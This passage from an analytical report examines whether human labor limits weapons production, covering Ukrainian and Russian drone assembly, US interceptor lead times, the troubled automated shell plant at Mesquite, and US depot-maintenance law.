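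Figures for Russia are less complete, and the best ones cover Shahed-type drones, which are long-range attack drones of Iranian design. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked documents from Rosatom, the state nuclear company, about a carbon-fiber plant that could supply bodies for 28,000 more of these drones a year by 2029. The documents describe this as a 78% increase, which implies that Russia now makes about 36,000 a year. *Ukraine's DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (OPB, 2025) cites experts who thought in April 2025 that Russia was still making more drones overall than Ukraine.

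Ukraine may have overtaken Russia in long-range drone production since then. It was making about 300 a day in August 2026, or roughly 110,000 a year, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). The two countries' figures aren't exactly comparable, because Ukraine's covers several types of drone and Russia's covers only one.

Ukraine's drone workforce is harder to measure than its drone output. SkyFall, which makes bombers, FPV drones and interceptors, has about 4,000 employees, a company representative said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Vampire bomber drones to be entirely produced in Ukraine by year's end* (2026). Company registers list TAF Industries, another large maker, with 71 employees and revenue of $130 million in 2024. That would be $1.8 million per employee, so many of the people who build TAF's drones are probably on other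 payrolls.

Employment in Ukraine's defense industry is clearly growing. Savchii and Schönborn write that defense technology firms founded before the invasion have increased their staff more than 25-fold and their revenue more than 100-fold. Revenue per worker has therefore risen about fourfold, although inflation and more expensive products may explain part of that. The Ukrainian Council of Defence Industry, a trade association, and a partner firm surveyed 27 manufacturers. *Ukraine's defense industry is growing faster than market can train personnel* reports that 74% of them had increased their staff by at least a quarter in a year, and none planned to stop hiring.

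### Assembling an FPV drone

*A drone made every three minutes* (Volynskyi, 2026) describes the assembly line at Vyrii Industries, a Ukrainian drone maker. One person there used to build four to six FPV drones a day. The company has since divided the work among a line of nine people, which finishes a drone every three minutes. One person assembles the frame, the next attaches the motors, another does the wiring, and the rest each add a further step. An inspector at the end checks every drone and returns faulty ones to the assembler with an explanation.

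Counting the inspector, each drone takes 30 minutes of labor, compared with 80 minutes to two hours under the old method, assuming an eight-hour day. Vyrii reorganized its workers and got most of the productivity gain one might hope for from a machine.

At this pace, about 2,100 people working full time could assemble 8.5 million drones a year. The real number must be higher, because many workshops are slower and the estimate leaves out everyone who makes parts or who packs, repairs or test-flies the drones. But final assembly takes a small workforce for a country of Ukraine's size.

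Assembly labor is also a small part of the cost. Savchii and Schönborn put the average price of an FPV drone at $500. If an assembler cost $5 an hour, the labor on Vyrii's line would come to $2.50 per drone. Replacing all ten people with a machine would save 0.5% of the price, before counting the cost of the machine.

Other factories use machines only sporadically at similar stages. SkyFall says it is automating parts of assembly. In May 2026, reporters for Fox News' *'A new kind of war'* visited a Ukrainian workshop where people moved between tables stacked with propellers and fiber-optic cable. One technician there said he built hundreds of components a day.

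Machines do more of the work before assembly starts. Ukrainian firms are short of operators for computer-controlled machine tools, which cut parts to a programmed shape. Electronics and motors are mostly made abroad. Savchii and Schönborn estimate that Ukrainian products make up 85% of the airframes in the country's uncrewed systems, but only 25% of the flight and speed controllers and 12% of the electric motors. China is the main foreign supplier. Russia's Shahed-type drones also contain Chinese parts (Zoria, 2026, *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles*), and neither government decides how many people work in the Chinese plants.

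### Why Ukrainian firms still use hands

Drone designs change quickly. In *TAF Industries CEO Volodymyr Zinovskyi*, an interview with the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET, Zinovskyi, who became head of TAF in early 2026, said rapid change was probably the company's biggest challenge. When Russian jamming makes a radio frequency useless, TAF has to change its components, but new ones take about two months to arrive. Some drones that the state bought centrally sat in a warehouse for six months and were out of date when units received them. TAF now replaces parts in such drones at its own expense.

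An assembler can learn in an afternoon to fit a different radio, while a machine may need new grippers, new software and a trial run, and the firm has to recover that cost before the next change. This is harder with small batches. Inkstick, an American foreign policy magazine, describes a basement workshop that builds each batch for a particular unit and the frequencies that still work in its sector. The workshop flies 10% of every batch outside the city before delivery.

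Russian missiles are another reason to keep production small and scattered, since home workshops reduce the risk of losing a factory to an airstrike, according to OSW. The founder of one basement workshop told OPB that he knew of at least 15 others in Kyiv. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine counts more than 160 companies that make FPV drones. If they shared production of 8.5 million drones a year equally, each would make about 145 a day, which is less than Vyrii's one line can make in eight hours. Big firms make far more than this average and small ones far less, so many producers make too few drones to justify an expensive machine.

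Willing workers are also easy to find. SkyFall's representative said the company had no trouble recruiting assemblers and that seamstresses and car mechanics had taken the job. The trade association's survey only partly supports this. Firms found engineers hardest to recruit, but 56% were hiring production staff and assemblers.

In the survey, 74% of Ukrainian firms offered exemption from mobilization as a benefit, so some of the people building drones would otherwise be available to an army that is short of soldiers. This gives the state a reason to want machines to do the work, and individual firms do not share that reason. The army loses fewer potential soldiers when firms hire people it would not draft, and according to LB.ua's *A constant engineering race* (2026), many women are becoming assemblers, molders and packers.

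### How Russia expanded

Russia started with a much larger arms industry and added workers on a scale that Ukraine could not. According to official estimates in The Moscow Times (2025), 600,000 to 700,000 people joined the defense industry in 2023 and 2024, bringing the total to about 3.8 million. Employment therefore grew by about a fifth. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025), an exile newspaper, gives a total of about 4 million and cites a 2024 statement in the Russian parliament that the industry needed about 400,000 more workers.

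These totals cover tanks, shells, aircraft and much else besides drones. They come from officials, who have reasons to present the war economy as strong. The shortage figure is more believable in one respect, because it was awkward for the government to admit.

Plants also increased the hours of their existing workers. Novaya Gazeta Europe reports compulsory 12-hour shifts and six-day weeks. Five people on that schedule work as many hours as nine people on a 40-hour week. Pay rose by 65% between 2022 and 2024, according to the same article. Some shop-floor jobs were advertised at about 150,000 rubles ($1,870) a month, nearly double the national median wage, according to The Moscow Times.

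The best-known drone plant is at Alabuga, a special economic zone in Tatarstan, about 900 kilometers east of Moscow. A separate August article in The Moscow Times (2025) reports that Alabuga's management planned to bring in up to 25,000 labor migrants, raising its workforce to 50,000, and to build a neighborhood for 50,000 people. Recruiters use social media, private agencies, and stories of successful Kyrgyz workers. It is unclear how many of the planned workers would have built drones. Satellite images are better evidence that the plant is growing. Zoria describes five new production halls, and NV's *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* reports underground workshops of about 42,000 square meters.

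Russia has also looked abroad for labor. Aberystwyth University's *Russia is turning to African women and conscripted North Koreans* (2025) describes the use of both groups as a response to the shortage of defense workers.

Russia and Ukraine both depend on people to make weapons, but the war has made it harder for those people to stop. A conscript from North Korea can hardly walk out of a Russian factory, and a Ukrainian assembler who quits may lose his exemption from the draft. This weakens the argument that human labor is a safeguard because workers can refuse.

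Meduza's *Russian defense companies have started cutting wages and hiring fewer employees* (2025) describes a Novaya Gazeta Europe study of job advertisements from 1,266 defense companies on one of Russia's largest employment sites. The study found that by 2025, demand for new workers had fallen to its lowest level since the invasion. Plants may have advertised fewer jobs because they had installed machines or because they had run short of money.

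Money looks more likely, since The Moscow Times describes a war industry under financial strain. The Insider's *All work and low pay* attributes Russia's labor shortage partly to its failure to raise productivity. Russia's industry ministry still acknowledged a shortage of nearly 1.9 million workers across industry in 2026, according to *russia's Industry Is Short of Young Workers, Funding, and Modernization* (2026), from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service. The service works for Russia's opponent in the war, so its verdict on Russian modernization deserves some suspicion, but The Insider gives a similar figure for manufacturing.

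### Automated lines in 2025 and 2026

In September 2026, the Russian drone maker Ushkuynik showed a machine that fits in a standard 40-foot shipping container. The company told the state news agency RIA Novosti that the machine assembles and tests up to 400 attack drones a day with no people in the production process (*"Ушкуйник" представил комплекс автоматической сборки БПЛА*, 2026). RIA Novosti was the main media partner of the trade event where Ushkuynik presented the machine, and its article does not mention a customer or any use in production.

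If the claim is true, the machine makes a drone every 3.6 minutes around the clock, slightly slower than Vyrii's team of nine people and an inspector. Matching its daily output by hand would take two and a half eight-hour shifts of that team, or about 25 people. The drone's design is also adapted to the container, which starts with large ready-made subassemblies, so part of the labor has moved to whoever makes them.

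Ushkuynik says its automated container can start work almost anywhere with little site preparation, so a country could disperse automated production as Ukraine disperses its workshops. This weakens one argument for assembling drones by hand. But the container also has no human inspector. At Vyrii, a person can reject a drone and tell the assembler what went wrong. In the container, the machine tests its own work, and people would learn of a fault it missed only when the drones failed in use.

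Ukraine's clearest case of drone factory automation is in Germany. In late 2025, the German firm Quantum Systems and Ukraine's Frontline Robotics announced what they called Europe's first fully automated, industrial-scale line for Ukrainian drones. They also planned to hire about 200 specialists, according to Scroll.media's *Frontline Robotics and Quantum Systems Launch Drone Production in Germany*. A spokesperson then told Rozouvan that automation would be gradual: "Initially, we'll assemble [the UAVs] manually" (*Quantum Systems and Frontline JV to produce 10,000 Zoom and Linza UAVs*).

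The Ukrainian-German venture's plant opened in February 2026. About 80% of its workers were Ukrainian, according to DroneXL (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian-German Enterprise Reaches Daily Production of 35 Linza 3.0 Drones* reports that by May the plant was making 35 drones a day. That is close to the pace it needs to fill its order for 10,000 drones in a year. In May the venture was also recruiting assemblers through a Quantum Systems job advertisement, *Drone Assembly Technician (m/f/d)* (2026).

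The German plant's owners started production by hand, although conditions there strongly favor automation. Wages are high, the plant is not under missile attack, the German government pays for production, and one customer has ordered 10,000 drones.

Manufacturers can raise output by redesigning the drone, without robots or many more workers. SkyFall says changes to its Vampire bomber helped raise capacity from 50,000 to 100,000 a year. Fire Point's technical director says in InternetUA's *Дрони-перехоплювачі, мільйони FPV і математика війни* (2026) that the company designed its long-range drones from the start to be cheap and easy to make in quantity. The company makes about 6,000 a month, twice as many as in 2025. Simple drones are also easier for machines to assemble, so these changes may make later automation easier.

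### Did they choose people, or just start with them?

The delay in installing machines explains well why the German plant hired workers. Its owners wanted automation from the beginning, but workers could start sooner.

Delay explains less in Ukraine, which was already making hundreds of thousands of drones in 2023. Three years is long enough to buy and install equipment for a half-hour job. When Vyrii reorganized its factory, it set up an assembly line staffed by people. This was sensible, and probably not just a stopgap, because designs change often and each drone needs little labor. But the choice was about cost, and SkyFall is automating some steps even though it has no shortage of assemblers.

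Russia's reliance on manual labor is harder to explain. Changing designs and scattered workshops explain less of it, because the Shahed is a more standard product than an FPV drone and Russia builds it largely in one place. Managers still planned to recruit 25,000 migrants in 2025, so they evidently did not expect machines to reduce their need for workers soon. Sanctions may have made automated equipment hard to buy, or cheap foreign labor may have made it unattractive.

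In both countries, wartime pressure favored adding workers over automating, contrary to the second step of the race argument, which is that people are the slow part. A firm that needs to double its output by next month can add a second line of ten people far sooner than it can design a machine. Replacing the assemblers would also save little time on each drone, because assembly takes about half an hour, while the wait for parts is about two months.

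The labor shortage pushes firms to automate, but it also slows automation. LB.ua lists process engineers, quality engineers and specialists in scaling up manufacturing among the workers Ukrainian firms cannot find. These are the people who would design an automated line. TAF's founder, Oleksandr Yakovenko, named other limits in dev.ua's *Ukraine is a laboratory country*, including too many different products, dependence on Chinese components, and the lack of a culture of serial production. In the trade association's survey, firms also asked for more predictable orders, which they would need before buying equipment that takes years to pay for itself.

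Some of these limits are already weakening. Zinovskyi expects the number of drone makers to keep falling, which would leave the remaining firms with longer runs of fewer models. AI could weaken the limits further if it becomes able to plan a production line or reprogram an assembly robot when the design changes, because firms would then need fewer of the engineers they cannot hire. But labor costs $2.50 per drone, so replacing the ten people on the line would be worthwhile only if a robot were very cheap or the army needed those people very badly.

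## Missile and shell production in the United States: where the time goes

An FPV drone takes about half an hour to assemble. The US Army expects to wait about two and a half years between ordering PAC-3 MSE interceptors and receiving the first one. The Patriot air defense system fires these interceptors at incoming missiles. Lockheed Martin makes them, and each costs about $3.9 million.

A 39-day air campaign against Iran in 2026 used up much of the American stock of such weapons. In August, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Pentagon was pressing industry to build weapons faster. Defense One's *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (2026) describes obstacles other than human slowness: money that Congress has not approved, a shortage of rocket motors, and the tests that any new missile has to pass. If human slowness were holding production back, the Pentagon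 would now have a strong reason to remove people from it.

### From appropriation to delivery

Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* divides the wait for a missile into three periods. In the first, after Congress provides the money, officials negotiate and sign a contract. The second lasts until the manufacturer delivers the first missile, and the third until it delivers the rest of that year's order. The table shows these periods for the PAC-3 MSE and the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile.

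| Period | PAC-3 MSE, fiscal 2026 order | JASSM, fiscal 2027 order |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the fiscal year to contract | about 2 months | 6 months |
| Contract to first delivery | 29 months | 36 months |
| First delivery to last | usually under 12 months | 11 months |

The PAC-3 MSE figures come from an article in Army Recognition, a defense news site, which reported that a contract was expected in December 2025 and deliveries from May 2028, 29 months later. The same article gives the production lead time as 34 to 36 months, which doesn't fit those dates. Park expects the first missiles of the much larger fiscal 2027 order in May 2029. Deliveries for both orders would then start 31 months after the beginning of their fiscal years, so 29 months is probably closer to the actual lead time.

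Neither Park nor the Army's budget paperwork breaks the 29 months down into materials, machining, assembly, inspection and testing, but the way the Army buys parts gives some idea of what takes longest. In the Department of Defense's *Exhibit MYP-1, Multiyear Procurement Criteria* (2023), the Army planned to buy 692 missiles over three years and set aside $252 million in the first year for slow-to-make parts for the second and third years' missiles. These parts include seekers, which guide the missile to its target, and solid rocket motors, according to HigherGov's *MSE Missile*. Ordering them a year or two ahead makes sense only if parts, rather than final assembly, hold up delivery.

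The Army also expected to save $79.8 million by committing to three years of orders at once, all of it on purchases from vendors and none on manufacturing. Although this figure measures money rather than time, it also suggests that much of what matters happens at the suppliers.

A fair estimate of the human share of the lead time has to include workers at every supplier as well as Lockheed's own. Rocket motor suppliers, for example, mix propellant, build a case and cast the propellant inside it. Machines could speed up that labor, but part of the time is spent waiting for the propellant to cure, which is a chemical process.

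Another part of the 29 months is time spent waiting in a queue. An order can be "in production" for months before anyone starts work on it. Park notes that lead times grow when customers order more than a manufacturer can build, or when it builds allies' missiles in between American ones. Seventeen other countries use the Patriot interceptor.

### How much faster without people?

Suppose people account for a share *h* of a process's lead time, and machines can do that part *k* times as fast. If the whole process used to take one unit of time, the part that doesn't depend on people still takes 1 − *h*, while the human part now takes *h*/*k*. The process therefore runs this many times as fast as before:

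1 / ((1 − *h*) + *h*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors. Even if the machines take no time, the speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − *h*).

Suppose a missile has a lead time of 24 months, two of which are spent on human checks. Doing the checks twice as fast would make the process about 1.04 times as fast (24/23), and removing them would make it about 1.09 times as fast (24/22). Removing people could double the speed only if they accounted for at least half the time.

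The published figures give similar results for contracting. If software could negotiate and sign a contract instantly, the first PAC-3 MSE would arrive after 29 months instead of 31, or 1.07 times as fast. The first JASSM would arrive after 36 months instead of 42, or 1.17 times as fast.

Nobody outside the industry can calculate *h* for production from these figures, but the next table shows how much the answer depends on it. The table assumes that machines do all the human work in the 29 months three times as fast, both at Lockheed and at its suppliers.

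| Assumed human share of the 29 months | New time to first delivery | Speed | Limit if human work took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 months | 1.07 times | 1.11 times |
| 25% | 24 months | 1.20 times | 1.33 times |
| 50% | 19 months | 1.50 times | 2.00 times |

A 50% gain would matter a great deal in a war. But it would require robots throughout the supply chain, including at small firms that make one bracket or valve, and somebody would first have to build and install them.

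The formula also assumes that the rest of the process stays the same. AI could shorten that too, for example by scheduling scarce motors better or by helping engineers design parts that take less time to make. A state could get these gains from AI without removing anyone.

In an office, *h* can be close to 1. In another invented example, approving a purchase takes 20 working days, and for 19 of them people are reading the file, writing about it or leaving it in an inbox. If software does their part 20 times as fast, approval takes about two days, which is about ten times as fast overall. The race argument is therefore much more convincing for paperwork than for building missiles.

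### Human delays that software can't remove

Legislators and senior officials cause some of the longest delays in missile production. In early 2026, the Pentagon began signing "framework agreements" with manufacturers, which set out how many missiles it hopes to buy over several years. Jerry McGinn, who studies the defense industry at CSIS, told Defense One that such an agreement is a "best faith effort" and not a contract. Congress still has to fund the purchases.

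The PAC-3 MSE is further along than most. In July 2026, the Army gave Lockheed a seven-year contract action worth up to $58.6 billion. It was "undefinitized," so Lockheed could start work before the two sides settled the price. This shortens contracting without replacing any negotiators. But the Army said the award came with no money at the time. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* adds that 92% of the interceptors requested for fiscal 2027 depended on a separate spending bill that might not pass.

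An AI agent could draft the contract, the budget request and the bill in an afternoon, but the delay comes from the people with authority over public money deciding whether to spend it. Removing those people would change the constitution of the government itself.

Officials may also not know how much to buy. The Government Accountability Office found no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to what the forces need, according to *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026). AI could help draw up such a plan, but the services would still have to agree on which wars to prepare for.

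### How many missiles a year

For a country short of missiles, the number delivered each year may matter more than the lead time for the first one. Lockheed makes about 650 PAC-3 MSEs a year, and about half go to the United States. At that rate, the 3,203 missiles in the fiscal 2027 request would take almost ten years to deliver. If Lockheed reaches its goal of 2,000 a year and the split stays the same, they would take a little over three. For THAAD, a longer-range interceptor, the American Enterprise Institute calculated that reaching the Pentagon's desired stock would take 27 years at the present maximum of 96 a year. At the planned 400 a year, it would take about six and a half.

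Machines have the clear advantage of being able to work all night. Pentagon budget documents define an economical production rate as one eight-hour shift, five days a week. That is 40 of the week's 168 hours, so equipment that never stopped could run more than four times as long. But people can also work nights in shifts, and Park writes that reaching the maximum rate requires hiring staff and clearing bottlenecks in the supply chain. A missing rocket motor would delay assembly at Lockheed whether robots or people did the work.

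The Pentagon is therefore also trying to expand supplier capacity. It has arranged for Lockheed's seeker supplier to triple production, which Army Recognition describes as relieving a critical constraint at the supplier level. Another agreement sets up a second source of rocket motors, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DoD signs framework agreements to expand PAC-3, THAAD interceptor production capacity*.

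Production was small because the government ordered little. Mark Cancian, who wrote the CSIS analysis with Park, told Federal News Network (2026) that munitions had trouble competing for money after the Cold War, when planners expected short regional wars. The United States bought an average of 86 Tomahawk cruise missiles a year over the past decade. A firm that builds a plant to make a thousand a year could be left with unused capacity when the next budget changes. The new agreements seem to have eased that worry, since publicly traded firms that signed them spent 31% more on plant and equipment in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

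Lockheed's expansion will use both more people and more machinery. The company has committed more than $9 billion to new capacity, including a center for advanced manufacturing methods in Camden, Arkansas. CSIS reports that PAC-3 MSE capacity is due to rise from about 600 to 2,000 a year by 2030, with 50% more jobs at Camden. If everyone at Camden built this missile, output per worker would be about 2.2 times as high as before. The comparison is rough because Camden also makes other weapons, but it suggests that the factory will need fewer people per missile even as it employs more overall.

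Simpler designs could save more time than any change in staffing. Anduril, a newer defense company, agreed in May 2026 to supply a cheap ground-launched cruise missile, the Barracuda-500M, and expects to deliver the first 1,000 in 2027. The Tomahawk, by comparison, takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. Cheap missiles cannot do everything expensive ones can, and new designs bring their own delays. Lockheed has announced a cheaper PAC-3 that would first fly in early 2028 and go into production 18 months later. By then, the standard interceptors in the 2027 order should be arriving.

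### What the tests are for

A new missile or shell goes through several kinds of tests before troops receive it. In supplier qualification, a firm must prove that a part, such as a rocket motor, performs as required before the part goes into a missile. In a first-article test, the manufacturer makes a few complete items on the production equipment, and the government checks them against the specification. In lot acceptance, inspectors test a sample from each batch, or lot, and accept or reject the whole batch based on the result.

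Testing a shell or a rocket motor often means firing it, so inspectors can't test them all. Suppose 2% of the shells in a batch are defective and inspectors fire 50. The chance that all 50 work and the batch passes is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If they fire 150, the chance falls to about 5%. A machine could load the gun and measure the results faster than a person, but a 50-shell test would still miss the defects just as often. AI would help more by examining X-ray images of every shell, which would catch some faults without firing.

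A defective lot of interceptors is expensive even if inspectors catch it. At 650 a year, Lockheed makes about 54 a month. Each missile costs about $3.3 million, excluding spares and other equipment, so a month's output is worth about $180 million. If those missiles share a faulty part, the Army cannot rely on any of them until somebody finds and replaces it, and the replacement may also have a long lead time.

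A fault that inspectors miss can stay hidden for years. The Army treats the PAC-3 MSE as a "certified round," which units can store or deploy without retesting. A separate program inspects and fires some stored missiles to check how they age, but a unit might learn that a particular missile is faulty only when that missile fails to stop an incoming one.

In the invented 24-month example, a state would gain little by skipping the checks. Suppose skipping them raised output in proportion to the time saved, from 100 missiles to 109, and all the checked missiles worked. If more than about 8% of the unchecked missiles failed, the state would have fewer working missiles than with the checks. The cuts to government test offices since 2025 are important for production because of the same trade-off.

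Poor workmanship can also hold up a factory directly. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that Lockheed can build only six or seven of the Navy's new hypersonic missiles a year, about half the target. The Government Accountability Office found that work standards for the missile were missing, inconsistent or unclear. Human work does limit production here, but replacing the workers with robots would not solve the problem, because engineers cannot program a robot without clear instructions. DLA's bot builders also needed clear instructions to automate office work.

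### The automated shell plant at Mesquite

Artillery shells are much simpler than interceptors, so they should be easier to automate. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US Army set a goal of producing 100,000 155mm shells a month by October 2025. General Dynamics was then the only American company making the shells' metal bodies, mainly at a century-old plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania. The Army paid it to set up another plant in Mesquite, Texas, where three lines were to make 30,000 a month.

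The fullest account of the project comes from ProPublica, which interviewed 36 current and former employees of the company, the Army, the Pentagon and the White House. Robot arms at Mesquite moved steel heated to 1,800 degrees into and out of the presses. The plant also used flow-forming, in which a machine squeezes and stretches a spinning piece of metal into shape. Repkon, a Turkish company that had never had a Pentagon contract, supplied the equipment.

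The choice was partly about speed. Repkon had a production line available, so General Dynamics expected to start sooner than if it bought traditional machines one at a time. Firat Gezen, who ran the company's ordnance business, still calls it "the fastest option available." This is fairly close to what the race argument predicts, but the Army was hurrying to supply a war, and ProPublica does not describe any aim to eliminate workers.

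The project then went as follows:

- In November 2022, the Army made the first award. It eventually ordered three lines without having seen a complete one at work.
- In April 2024, General Dynamics failed to carry out a scheduled first-article test. The plant opened the next month, and the Army described it as "state-of-the-art" in the U.S. Army's *Army opens new munitions facility*.
- In June 2025, the company missed another first-article test. The Army considered ending its management of the lines, according to a letter that Breaking Defense obtained.
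- In August 2025, the Army stopped work on two of the three lines. It lifted the order in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Moves Ahead With Delay-Plagued General Dynamics Ammo Plant* (2026).
- In July 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the plant had never made a metal part that met the contract's specifications.

The Army puts the cost at $533 million. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Brent Ingraham, the Army's head of acquisition, told Congress in February, "I'm not happy with where we are at Mesquite either." The Army says it will recover money through discounts on later orders.

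The Repkon line was designed for an older shell made of a different steel. Former workers told ProPublica that machines cracked the steel, that staff hit the presses with sledgehammers to keep them working, and that robots caught fire, dropped hot metal and smashed into other equipment. General Dynamics told the inspector general that it had met or exceeded requirements. A company spokesperson said ProPublica's reporting mischaracterized what happened, but did not specify any errors.

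Automation clearly did not make production fast at Mesquite, but it is harder to say how much it was to blame. The robots failed often, but so did the metal-shaping process, and human loaders would not have stopped the machines from cracking steel. The clearer mistake was buying three lines before anyone had shown that one could make the right shell. A trial would have taken some time in 2022 but might have saved the Army several years.

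The workers also had little oversight of the machines they stood next to. Former employees said that Repkon refused to share passwords for important equipment and that somebody in Turkey sometimes moved the machines remotely. Two former workers said that General Dynamics staff tore out hardware to cut off the remote access. Any army that buys automated plants could have this problem, because the people on the factory floor can correct a machine only if its maker lets them.

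Army Times (2026) reported that the Army was getting 36,000 shells a month by March 2026 and that metal parts were the main limit. Even with all 30,000 from Mesquite, it would have had only 66,000, so the plant's failure worsened a large shortfall that would have existed anyway.

General Dynamics is now spending $200 million of its own money to restart the plant and is ending its partnership with Repkon, according to Bloomberg Government's *General Dynamics Will Spend $200 Million to Reboot Ammo Plant* (2026). It is replacing most of the Turkish equipment with traditional machines like those in Scranton and expects to start production in 2027. The Army expects 20,000 shells a month, a third fewer than originally planned. General Dynamics has also hired Deterrence, a three-year-old company, to add AI to the plant. Software that detects when a press is drifting out of adjustment could be useful,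 but only once the presses can make good shells.

The same company has automated another stage of shell production, apparently with more success. The U.S. Army's *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production* describes a General Dynamics plant that fills, assembles and packs 155mm shells, work the company had never done for this model. Government staff reviewed its documents and visited the plant, and one visitor said all the processes were automated. However, the article is about the plant's opening, which may not show how well production works. Mesquite's opening also went well, but three former workers said the shells on display at Mesquite had come from elsewhere.

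### Keeping people away from explosives

Mesquite makes only the metal bodies. Another plant then fills them with explosive, often by melting TNT and pouring it in. An accident during filling can kill everyone in the building. A basic rule of US military explosives safety is to expose as few people as possible to as little explosive as possible, for as short a time as possible.

Remote operation follows from this rule. The operator sits behind a thick wall or in another building and watches by camera while a machine pours, presses or drills the explosive. The motive is to protect people, as with Ukraine's ground robots, so a plant would have good reason to operate remotely even if the machine were slower.

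Machines that protect workers by letting them stay farther from explosives may also raise output. Safety rules limit how much explosive a building can hold according to its distance from people and other buildings, so a plant that moves its staff farther away may be able to process more at a time.

When a machine that fills shells jams, somebody may have to enter a room with half-filled shells and equipment in an unknown state, which could be riskier than the routine work the machine replaced. Engineers therefore fit interlocks, devices that stop the machinery when a person comes near. Former workers at Mesquite said that safety gates meant to do this failed to shut the machines down. Those machines held hot steel, but in a filling plant the same fault could leave a worker beside a moving press loaded with explosive.

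## Repair and maintenance: depot law, F-35 software and small ship crews

The Pentagon expects to keep repairing its F-35 fighters until 2088. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) puts the cost of operating and supporting the American jets over the life of the program at $1.6 trillion. That expense gives the Pentagon a reason to use less labor in repair, but US law is unusually specific about who must do the work in this part of defense supply.

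### Who may repair American weapons

The main federal rules are in the U.S. Code chapter *Contracting for Performance of Civilian Commercial or Industrial Type Functions* (2024). They apply to depot-level work, meaning the overhaul, upgrade or rebuilding of equipment, wherever the work is done. This includes rebuilding a truck's engine but not changing its tire.

Section 2464 requires the Pentagon to keep a core repair capability that is "Government-owned and Government-operated," including government personnel, equipment and buildings. The stated purpose is to have "a ready and controlled source of technical competence" in a war or other emergency. The secretary of defense decides which capabilities are core and must give government depots enough peacetime work to stay competent and to expand in a crisis. The requirement does not cover nuclear aircraft carriers, the most secret programs,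 or commercial products that the military buys with little or no modification.

Section 2466 allows a military department or defense agency to spend no more than 50% of its depot maintenance funds in any year on contracts for work by people outside the federal government. The rest must pay for work "by employees of the Department of Defense." Congress raised the limit from 40% in 1997.

The secretary can waive both rules:

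| | Core capability (section 2464) | 50% limit (section 2466) |
|---|---|---|
| **What a waiver allows** | The Pentagon may consider contracting out a core workload | Contractors may receive more than half the money for one fiscal year |
| **Grounds** | National defense no longer requires the government to do the work itself | National security makes the waiver necessary |
| **Role of Congress** | Receives a report, and the waiver takes effect after 30 days of continuous session | Receives a notice with the reasons |

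Congress does not have to approve either waiver. An official who believed the United States was falling behind China could cite that as a national security reason for exceeding the 50% limit, although only the secretary can sign the waiver. Work that private employees do at a government depot under a formal partnership needs no waiver, because it does not count toward the 50%.

The law has not guaranteed a strong government repair capability for the F-35. Section 2464 requires core capabilities to cover essential weapons within four years of their first being ready for operations. The Marine Corps declared its F-35s ready in 2015, the Air Force in 2016 and the Navy in 2019, so the last deadline passed in 2023. In 2026, GAO reported that the program was still trying to expand repair capacity because it had put buying aircraft ahead of building depots. This suggests that meeting the requirement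 depends heavily on money and attention, though it does not prove a breach, since the secretary decides what is core.

### Would a government-owned robot comply?

Congress wrote these rules to keep work from going to contractors, and neither section mentions robots. If a depot buys a robot arm and an employee operates it, the equipment is government-owned and the operator is government personnel, so the arrangement appears to satisfy both sections.

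A depot with almost no staff is a harder case. Section 2464 lists government personnel as part of the core capability, which suggests that some are required, but it sets no minimum number and reserves no tasks for them. Under section 2466, a court or an auditor would have to decide whether a dozen employees watching a hundred robots are performing the repairs. They probably are, because people who control machines are generally said to perform the work, as when a crane operator lifts a load.

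A contractor's robot would not count as government-owned equipment. It is less clear whether the 50% limit would cover the robot's work, because the limit applies to work by "non-Federal Government personnel" and a robot is not personnel. A contractor would still find it hard to exploit this wording, because the remaining money must be spent on work by Pentagon employees.

The 50% limit could even bring work back to the government if depots automate. Suppose a service spends $50 million a year on contractors and $50 million on its own depots, and robots cut the depots' costs by 40%, to $30 million, for the same work. If the service reduces its budget to match, contractors receive 62.5% of the remaining $80 million. To comply, the service would have to move $12.5 million of the contractors' work to its depots, which could do it for $7.5 million. Each side would then receive $37.5 million.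 The depots would be doing a larger share of the repairs, possibly with fewer people.

Other parts of the chapter make it easier to replace an employee with a machine than with a contractor. Before contracting out a function that its civilian employees perform, the Pentagon must generally hold a formal competition, consult the employees at least monthly while preparing it, and show that the savings will reach a set threshold. The chapter has no comparable procedure for a depot that buys a robot. Section 2474 directs the secretary to encourage depots to "reengineer industrial processes" and allows the services to run trials aimed at shortening repairs.

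Section 2472 forbids managers from capping the number of depot employees and requires them to manage staff according to the workload and available funding. This protects mechanics from an arbitrary hiring freeze, but it also gives managers a reason to employ fewer mechanics if a robot halves the workload.

Every two years, the Pentagon must report to Congress on its core capabilities, which it measures in direct labor hours. Automation could make this measure misleading. If a robot cuts a job from ten hours of labor to two, a depot that repairs just as many engines would appear to be doing much less. The Pentagon would need another measure to show whether the depot could still cope with a war.

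### Jobs and oversight

These laws protect public jobs and the government's control of its repair capacity, but they do not give a mechanic the right to inspect a repair, reject it or stop a machine. A depot could comply fully with 500 employees who follow the scheduling software in everything they do. It could also break the law despite having 20 experienced inspectors with the power to refuse any bad repair, because those inspectors work for a contractor.

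Still, protecting jobs can help protect oversight. A mechanic who rebuilds engines every week is better able to notice when a robot has done it badly. The rule on peacetime workload partly addresses Kulveit and colleagues' worry about lost skills, because it keeps people working. But the rule assigns the work to a facility, so robots there could do all of it while the staff lose their skills.

Ownership also affects oversight, as workers at Mesquite found when the Turkish supplier would not share its passwords. The F-35's logistics software has a similar problem on a much larger scale.

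### What the F-35's software was meant to do

The Pentagon began developing the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) in 2002, a year after the F-35 program started. Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, led the work. "Autonomic" meant that the system would manage itself. Earlier aircraft had simpler systems that handled fewer tasks, while ALIS was meant to combine operations, diagnostics, repairs, spare parts, training and mission planning in more than 65 applications.

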